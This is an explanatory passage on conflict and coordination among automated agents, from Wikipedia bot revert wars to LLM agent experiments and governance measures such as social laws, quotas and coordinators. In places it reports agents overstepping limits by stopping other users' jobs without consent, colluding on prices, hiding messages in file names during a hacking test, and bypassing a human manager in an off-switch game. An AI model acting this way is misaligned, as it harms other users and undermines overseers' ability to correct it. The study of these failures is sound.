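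On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Pairs of bots tended to revert each other about equally often, typically with a month between reverts, and some continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple programs designed to help can end up in lasting conflict. They added that bots make far more edits than people do, and that reverts are a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed that the problem ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began storing those links centrally.

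Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that most of these reverts were not disagreements. One example involves the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An editor changed the dash in its title in 2009, and a bot, Xqbot, updated an old address so that it led straight to the new title. Seven months later, another editor changed the dash back, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the address again, which restored its earlier version. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both bots were running the same code, and each was responding to an editor's title change.

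In Geiger and Halfaker's data, which covered seven languages, 93.9 per cent of the 561,936 reverts between bots drew no revert in return on the same article. Using the notes that bots leave with their edits, they classified about 0.5 per cent of the total as possible fights. That figure leaves out reverts made more than 180 days after the original edit, so it may miss some slow disputes. Without that filter, reverts that were suspicious or impossible to classify still came to only 3.5 per cent.

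The two studies disagree more about what to count than about the edits themselves. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts between each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. Two bots that repair links can revert each other on hundreds of different articles without fighting over any one of them, yet that count suggests a long-running conflict. Geiger and Halfaker looked at each article separately, which is a better way to find contests. They are long-standing Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that hosts the site, so they had some stake in its reputation. But they also knew enough to explain what the edits were for, and they published their data and code.

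A few cases were genuine conflicts. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. They reverted each other 41 times on one page before anyone noticed. In 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then restored. They reverted each other 41 times on one page in four days, and 396 times across 15 pages. In a third case, an administrator who was renaming a category updated one bot's instructions but forgot the other's.

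*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still describes pairs of bots that reverted each other for years without anyone stepping in. Mathbot and FrescoBot show that this can happen, though it seems to have been rare. Even the worst cases were much milder than the contest between Anthropic's three backend agents. Simple programs can waste effort for years, but they repeat the same actions instead of escalating. FrescoBot could not reason about who kept lengthening the links, so it could not suspect sabotage and try to disable Mathbot's account.

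### Crawlers that read everything

Wikipedia now has a problem with outside programs called crawlers, which download web pages automatically. AI companies use them to collect training data. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers.

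The cost depends on which pages the crawlers request as well as how many. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to readers. If a thousand people in one region read the same article, only the first request has to travel to a core data centre. If a crawler requests a thousand obscure articles once each, nearly all of its requests have to go there. Bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, they therefore cause roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people do.

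Similar behaviour makes demand for a scarce service swing, but here it helps. Many people read the same few articles, and one copy of an article can serve any number of them. Crawlers cause the strain because they request a wide range of articles.

That strain leaves less room for surges in human interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled the normal network traffic. Some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The crawlers and the readers had unrelated goals, but they needed the same connections.

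Wikimedia may be partly to blame. A volunteer commenting on the article pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had little choice but to fetch the files one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also take content that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Petrillo and Müller add in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams in one large company may collect the same data without knowing about each other. Some crawlers also ignore the site's published limits or disguise their identity.

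The problem is harder to measure when bots imitate people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 that looked human but turned out to come from bots. Hale (2026), in *New report claims bot traffic is growing 6.5 times faster than human*, reports that AI traffic across the web is growing at that rate, although a fast growth rate does not show how large the total is.

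### People who act through AI

A crawler needs no person once it is running, but many people work closely with AI. When they come to perceive, decide or act through it, so that person and machine behave as one actor, the change is sometimes called cyborgization. The word has no settled use. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg" in 1960 for a human body that built-in devices would help to regulate in space, and some writers still reserve the term for implants. In the broader sense, a driver who follows every instruction from a navigation app is already partly cyborgized.

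Navigation apps illustrate the effect of wider reach. Suppose a thousand drivers commute on a main road, where the journey takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, or 40 minutes in total. An app then shows them a residential street, where the journey takes 16 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars. If the drivers spread out until neither route is faster, 200 of them use the street and everyone's journey takes 36 minutes. Each driver saves four minutes, but the street's residents now have 200 commuters driving past their homes.

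If the app instead tells all thousand drivers that the street is empty and they all believe it, the journey takes 116 minutes. Real apps update their advice too often to produce a result that bad, but the milder problem does occur. In 2018, the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about sixty streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps had been sending so many of them through.

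In this example, each driver could now use streets that only local people had known about. The number of drivers stayed the same, and a person still drove every car.

### Does keeping a person in charge reduce the risk?

There is a reasonable case that conflict is less likely when a person acts through AI than when software acts by itself. The person adds no new actor and may know things the software doesn't. Piet's agent had no way to learn about Omar's report, but Piet might have heard about it if he had discussed the old logs over lunch. People also share habits of consideration that nobody has to spell out in a request, and they can expect blame if they delete a colleague's work.

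*Cyborgism* (2023), a LessWrong post by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a co-author who writes as Janus, proposed that AI safety researchers use language models to extend their own thinking, for example by generating many continuations of a text and choosing which to pursue. The person would supply the goals and the long-term planning. Dupuis and Janus preferred this to turning the models into independent agents, which they considered more dangerous, but they acknowledged that the same tools could speed up the development of more powerful AI. They wrote about research and did not examine what happens when many such pairs of person and model share a resource.

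Wikipedia gives some indirect support for keeping people responsible. Its English edition requires approval for each task a bot performs on articles, and the person who runs the bot has to answer complaints. The bot disputes ended because people talked to each other or noticed the problem. For instance, RussBot's developer saw that it was undoing another bot's changes to a category, corrected the cause and wrote to the other bot's developer.

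Those disputes lasted days or years, though, so people had time to talk. People were behind every program in the flash crash too, but the fund sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Accountability may make people more careful beforehand, but it can't stop a fast loop unless someone is watching and can interrupt it.

A dispute between people can also spread through bots. When the second editor changed the dash in the Japan article's title, DarknessBot reverted 25 pages within minutes, because so many old addresses led to the article. No one was harmed, but one person's decision had changed 25 pages, and the editor didn't have to look at any of them. People took two months and 17,500 words to settle another dispute involving Mathbot.

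More plans per person is probably the main reason for expecting cyborgization to raise the risk. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Piet each run five tasks through AI at once. The three of them still make only three pairs of people, but their 15 plans make 75 pairs in which the plans belong to different people. In general, if each of *u* people has *m* plans, the number of such pairs is

m² × u(u − 1)/2

so it grows with the square of the number of plans each person runs. Attention moves in the other direction. If Ruth has an hour a day to check on her tasks, one plan gets the whole hour, while each of five gets 12 minutes. She may well use those minutes to see whether the task is going well for her, and the effect on Omar's work will appear in Omar's files.

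Having 75 pairs instead of three pairs doesn't necessarily mean 25 times as many collisions. Many small tasks may touch less than one large one did, and a person who finishes work sooner frees the server sooner. But both effects shrink if people use the time they save to start more tasks, which seems likely.

Finally, rivals may consult the same model. If a chatbot advises both sides of a deal to insist on more than half, they get stuck, like two agents whose commitments clash. If it advises both to ask for half, they agree at once. The advice therefore has to remain good when the other side receives it too, and a model given only one client's account may not take that into account.

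### Personal agents by the million

Personal agents spread quickly in 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can, on their own initiative, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

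People with accounts may not use them regularly, so these figures don't show how many agents are active at any moment. Even a small fraction of account holders could matter to a small business. If one in ten thousand of those 10 million account holders had an agent looking for a table at the same restaurant, the restaurant would receive a thousand requests.

Whether such a product adds an actor depends on how its owner uses it. If Ruth reads each email before it goes out, she is still the one acting, with a wider reach. If her agent writes to suppliers while she sleeps, it is a new actor using her name. A supplier can't easily tell which of them wrote, so it doesn't know whether a person will read a reply saying the order conflicts with someone else's.

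There is no direct evidence on how often people who act through AI come into conflict with one another. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that each served a different user, but the users existed only in the written scenarios and could not step in. Anthropic's backend agents had no person to consult during their four hours, although many of them asked for one. Wikipedia's bot owners did step in, but their bots followed fixed rules and could not make plans. A useful experiment would give the same office tasks to people working without AI, people who approve an agent's every step, and agents working without people, and then compare how much of each other's work the members of each group destroy per finished task.

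## What prevents collisions, and what does each measure cost?

The shop could have saved the order logs in four ways. Omar's agent could have worked from its own copy, or the shop could have banned agents from deleting files they hadn't created. One agent could have handled all three requests, or Piet's agent could have asked the others before deleting anything. Reserving disk space and server time for Omar would not have saved the logs, but his agent needed those too. In order, these five measures change what the agents share, what their plans may contain, who decides, what the agents know, and how much of each resource an agent gets.

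### Separate resources

Separation prevents collisions by removing the shared resource. A private copy of the logs would have protected a condition Omar's plan relied on, and a private server would also have ended the competition for disk and processors. Separation can't help when users want incompatible things from one object, as when three agents had to rewrite the same backend in three languages.

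Giving each group of agents its own service also requires more spare capacity. In the earlier example, a hundred independent agents sharing one service needed about 70 places. If they are split into ten groups of ten, each group's service needs about 9.1 places for the same margin of two typical swings, or about 91 in all, because a busy group can't use a quiet group's empty places.

Agents that keep apart also collaborate less, as some did in Anthropic's game-building project. Giving each agent its own copy of the shared files often only delays the collision until someone has to combine the copies.

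Limiting permissions is a cheaper way to separate agents, because they can share one server without all being able to change everything on it. Reid and colleagues suggest applying two practices from human organisations to AI agents: give each role only the permissions it needs, and don't let the same actor both start and approve an important action. Under the second rule, Piet's agent could have proposed deleting the logs but not deleted them on its own. This can cause delays, because a request made at eleven at night may wait until someone arrives in the morning.

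### Rules fixed in advance

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If one person programmed them all, that person would have to rewrite the programs whenever a robot arrived or left. If the robots instead resolved each encounter as it happened, they might have to negotiate at every step or overload a central supervisor with requests.

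Their alternative was a social law, a limit on every robot's actions that the designers set before any robot makes a plan. For example, every robot might have to keep to the right of a path. This rules out all plans that use the left side, but robots never have to negotiate to avoid a head-on collision.

Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated how several such laws affect journey times on a square grid where robots receive destinations at random times. The table applies their formulas to ten robots on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, for a journey that would take 100 steps for a robot alone on the grid. It leaves out smaller terms, which matter less on larger grids.

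| Traffic rule | Time for the journey |
|---|---|
| All robots follow one fixed route through every cell | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Robots take turns to move | About 1,000 |
| One-way streets, with a compulsory wait near the destination | About 300 |
| One-way streets without the wait | About 150, if the first step after a stop takes 1.5 times as long |

The fixed route works even for robots that can't sense each other, but it leaves them nothing to plan. The one-way system requires each robot to see the cells next to it. Traffic direction alternates between left and right from one main row to the next, and between up and down from one main column to the next. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. A robot leaves these main streets only to enter the block that contains its destination, where special rules keep it clear of the others. Each robot can choose its own route and the order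 of its errands without ever colliding with another.

Crowded grids need stricter rules. When the number of robots grows in proportion to the width of the grid, Shoham and Tennenholtz have all the robots travel around one large loop. Each destination is then at most 400 steps away on this grid, but a robot with several errands may need several laps.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a law is a set of rules, each forbidding an action under a given condition. A law is useful if every agent can always plan a way from one important state to another, whatever the others do within the law. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer actions to plan with. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. Shoham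 and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but designers need to solve the problem only once for a given system.

A suitable law for the shop might require agents to move other people's files to an archive for thirty days instead of deleting them. This would have preserved Omar's logs without any discussion. But Piet's saving would have come a month later, and Ruth's and Omar's agents would have had even less disk space to share.

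All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the rules. Language-model agents often don't, as Paliskara and colleagues found when they gave house rules to agents that placed group orders and bookings. One rule for food orders was not to remove or swap another person's items unless that person's agent had agreed. With the rules in their instructions, Opus 5 teams honoured one user's special request in 58 per cent of runs, up from 44 per cent, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61 per cent, up from 37. With a coordinator and no rules, the figures were 88 per cent for Opus 5 and 75 per cent for Sonnet 5. Even with the rules, agents made more than 90 per cent of their harmful changes to someone else's items before that person's agent had sent them any message.

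Software can enforce a rule that agents forget. Paliskara and colleagues also changed the ordering system so that an agent could not place an order while it had unread messages. When they reran cases in which the team had failed to honour the request, Opus 5 teams honoured it 73.1 per cent of the time with the check, and Sonnet 5 teams 62.3 per cent. Some of these successes were due to chance, since rerunning the same cases without the check gave 45.5 and 30.3 per cent. The check adds little delay when messages are short, but an agent that writes a lot could delay everyone's dinner.

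### Locks, quotas and prices

A lock gives one agent sole use of something until it has finished. It would have prevented the lost deposit described earlier, because the second program could not have read the bank balance until the first had written its new total. But locks make other agents wait, and careless locking can lead to deadlock, in which two agents each hold a file that the other needs. A small social law requiring every agent to lock the orders file before the customer file would prevent this.

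Locks control when each agent can use a resource, while quotas limit how much each can use. For the four agents described earlier, which share a server that slows down with use, a quota of 0.125 each would hold usage to the level that is best for all of them. Equal quotas work badly when jobs are worthless until they are finished. If four jobs each need 40 units from a budget of 100, equal shares of 25 finish none of them, but giving two jobs 40 units each finishes both.

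A price lets agents with more valuable work use more. Suppose the four agents on the slowing server must pay *p* for each unit of use. An agent's payoff becomes

xᵢ(1 − X) − pxᵢ

and it now stops adding use when xᵢ = 1 − X − p. To bring the total for *n* identical agents down to the best level, one half, the price has to be

p = (n − 1)/(2n)

For four agents, the charge is 0.375, which equals the harm that an extra unit of use does to the other three. The charge makes each agent consider that harm, even if it knows nothing about the others.

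However, the price leaves the agents worse off unless they get the revenue back. Each would use 0.125 and keep only about 0.016 after paying, less than the 0.04 it got without the price. Returning the revenue in equal shares, for example, would raise each payoff to 0.0625. The person setting the price also has to know how many agents there are and how quickly the server slows down. If users have unequal budgets, a price may favour the richest user over the one with the most important work.

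### What fishing villages can teach

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) studies fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities manage without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. In the Turkish fishery at Alanya, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Cheating was hard because anyone who took another fisher's spot would meet the person whose turn it was.

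Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share. The resource has clear boundaries and a clearly defined group of permitted users. The rules fit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules, and large systems organise these functions in layers.

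Some of these principles suit software agents better than fishers. A server can log every request, so monitoring costs almost nothing. Others are difficult to apply. An owner can start a hundred copies of an agent in a minute, which makes it hard to say who the users are. Penalties also have to fall on the owner rather than the agent because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents' identities are short-lived and an organisation can't deter an agent by threatening dismissal or legal liability.

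The evidence on letting agents make their own rules is mixed. In Rehm's fishing game, the agents' own rules helped when fish were plentiful but hardly at all in a shortage. The communities Ostrom studied had often refined their rules over generations, while Rehm's agents had a few rounds to refine theirs.

### Putting someone in charge

When resources are short, somebody has to decide which work matters most. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, to the teams sharing a computing budget. In one version only the lead could make changes to jobs, while in another it could only give advice. Either way, teams with a lead did better than leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value.

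The best leads were told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource and to treat giving a user nothing as a normal outcome. With four or eight users, their teams even outscored the coordinator. The comparison is unfair to the coordinator, because every lead was also told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator had only the users' requests to do its best for everyone.

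A lead was much less useful in the merge queue. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead with no guidance lowered the value merged from 65 to 38 per cent of the best possible for Opus 5, and from 55 to 44 per cent for Sonnet 5. The table shows the average over all three scenarios for teams that received a human release manager's priority order. Most variants ran only five times per scenario, so small differences mean little.

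| Merge queue | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team with no extra instructions | 81% | 78% |
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Agents know the priority order | 96% | 83% |
| Agents also have to drop the last item | 81% | 98% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 76% | 83% |
| Lead also announces that the last item is out | 97% | 97% |

Telling agents to drop the last item greatly helped Sonnet 5 but undid the whole gain for Opus 5, so a fix for one model can harm another. In the most successful variant, a human judged what mattered and an agent announced it early.

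An agent can also take authority by acting first. In the shared-budget runs, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because an agent had finally cut the less valuable jobs. A strict rule against touching other people's work could therefore lower scores unless someone else has the authority to make those cuts.

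Only a human arbiter can change the agents' instructions, but people work slowly. If 1 per cent of pairs collide and each collision takes ten minutes to settle, the arbiter has about 19 minutes of work with twenty agents (190 pairs) and more than eight hours with a hundred (4,950 pairs). Reid and colleagues therefore want oversight to rely less on people reviewing each case and more on limits built into the system.

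### When messages help

Messages can prevent collisions that come from missing information, such as the loss of Omar's logs, if they arrive in time. In Paliskara's group orders, agents often placed the order without having read the special request, and fairly often ignored it even when they had it in view. Depending on the model, the team honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of cases when the agent had it in view, and in 19 to 36 per cent when it didn't.

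Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and facts that only one agent held favoured the better one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

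More structured requests help with some of this. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in ordinary sentences, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, so the contractor gets a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the chatbot had needed to complete a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have prompted a question. But a form only covers gaps that its designer foresaw, and few designers would include a field for whether colleagues may need these logs tomorrow.

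Messages did not improve results for four of the five models at the clinic, where agents often failed to act on facts they already had. Opus 5 agents mostly looked for a later appointment instead of moving a routine one, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waiting list or advice.

Paliskara and colleagues therefore told the agents not to fob off urgent patients, to act on information that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both teams beat their coordinators, which reached 84.3 and 74.2 per cent without these instructions. For Opus 5, the first instruction probably accounted for most of the gain, since every set of instructions that included it scored within two points of the best. Sonnet 5 also needed the second instruction.

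None of these fixes works in every setting. Appointing a lead greatly improved results with the shared budget but worsened them in the hardest merge queue. In the group orders, letting only a lead place the order helped about as much as running the same case again. The researchers could choose a good fix because they had first studied hundreds of failures in each setting, which the owner of a small shop is unlikely to do.

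### Agents that can cooperate can also collude

Agents can benefit from coordinating even when no one else does. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price and customers choose the cheapest. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

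A short calculation shows why such a deal can last. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of M a round. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes all of M once, but the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. If it values each round at δ times the one before, keeping the agreement is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers need a patience of at least about 0.67 to keep prices high, and eight need at least 0.875. At 0.95, the level that would have saved the electricity reserve described earlier, up to twenty sellers could keep prices high. In both cases, an agent holds back today because others will hold back tomorrow, and the only difference is whether people outside the group gain or lose.

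Cutting off communication may not prevent this. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs would also match if they competed down to 10. Anthropic doesn't say how high these prices were. But a public list lets each seller see and punish a price cut. The same kind of visibility helped the clinic's agents work around each other without messages.

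In his August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that training creates a similar dilemma. He describes OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They used file names as a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a directing agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the case offers little evidence of how well monitoring would have worked.

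Competitive training has the opposite drawback, as the Vending-Bench agents showed. Training agents to resist manipulation may make them persist with their current task even when a person wants to stop them. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a group encourages it to claim credit for others' work. Anderson doesn't think having another AI system check for bad behaviour would solve this, because agents may learn to hide bad behaviour that still earns a reward. He doesn't say how to balance these pressures, and he says researchers are far from understanding how they interact.

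### The risks of a single coordinator

A coordinator handles every request, so its mistakes can affect every user. If a coordinator serving three users has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error each week, all three lose their work together about once in two years. Three separate agents with independent errors would hardly ever all fail in the same week.

A coordinator also puts privacy at risk. Reid and colleagues note that developers train language models mainly to serve one user at a time, and that such models can't reliably keep one party's information from another. Ruth might tell a coordinator that she is looking for another job, and it might repeat this to Omar to explain why her project can wait.

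Whoever instructs the coordinator also decides whose work gets priority. A coordinator that ranks jobs strictly by value can leave the same user with nothing every week. That may be the best use of the budget, but the user may reasonably want a way to object.

### Deferring alone but not together

People can limit these dangers if agents accept correction, but agents that would each accept it alone may not accept it as a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this with two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask the marketing manager to decide. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, 40 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second.

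Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. If the other campaign is off, asking the manager is worth 0.49 and launching directly is worth 0.48, so each agent asks.

When both agents are active, they stop deferring to the manager. If both ask before launching, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first expects 0.41 if it launches without asking. The second then expects only 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Now they expect −0.10 and 0.10, much less than if both had asked, yet neither would gain by switching back to asking while the other still launches. Each launches to stop the manager from running only the other's campaign, which it believes will lose money.

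The example is sensitive to its assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues gave the agents an expected profit of 0.48, just below the 0.5 at which even a lone agent would stop asking, and had them choose at the same time without communicating. They report that the same result holds for many other ways of combining two actions, but they haven't tested it on language models. The result also depends on the manager making mistakes, because asking would never be worse than launching if the manager always chose the best option.

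There is also a proof that the problem disappears when the effects of the two actions simply add up. If each campaign had its own budget and its own customers, two agents that ask when alone would also ask together. Besides preventing collisions, separation may therefore help keep a group of agents under human control.

### Who can set rules for other people's agents?

The shop's owner can order all three agents to follow the same rule, but this is harder when the agents have different owners. Reid and colleagues wrote an August 2026 framework for the Australian government that covers agents working across organisations. They distinguish three situations by the rules that all the agents share.

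| Situation | Who can impose rules | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | It knows where each agent comes from |
| Several organisations join a shared scheme | Each for its own agents, and the scheme for everyone | The scheme vouches for its members |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody for everyone, though some may adopt common standards | Proof in each case, or no trust at all |

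An organisation can move from the first situation to the third without noticing. If the shop builds an agent to answer customers' emails and a customer's own agent starts writing to it, the shop is now dealing with an agent that it doesn't govern and that has never received its rules.

This limits the available measures. The shop can still separate its resources and restrict its own agents' permissions without anybody's consent. A social law requires the other owners' agreement and a way to check that they comply. A team lead works only if every user accepts its decisions, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which arise on their own may not have one. Reid and colleagues argue that some gaps are too large for single organisations or voluntary groups to close. They describe those gaps for governments but don't recommend particular laws.

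The operator of a shared resource often has more power than any of the agents' owners. The check for unread messages worked because it was part of the ordering system, so it would have applied to every agent, whoever owned it. Wikipedia can also refuse to approve a bot. But the operator may write rules to suit itself, as when an online marketplace favours its own products.

Operators also need rules they can enforce on users they don't know. A restaurant could limit each customer to one table, but an agent trying to reserve every table in town could book under forty names. A deposit of 20 euros a table would tie up 800 euros for forty tables, whatever names the agent used. A quota works only if the operator can tell customers apart, which is why Reid and colleagues count reliable agent identities among the foundations for other safeguards. Deposits don't require reliable identities, but they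 also turn away some people who wanted only one table and didn't have 20 euros to spare.
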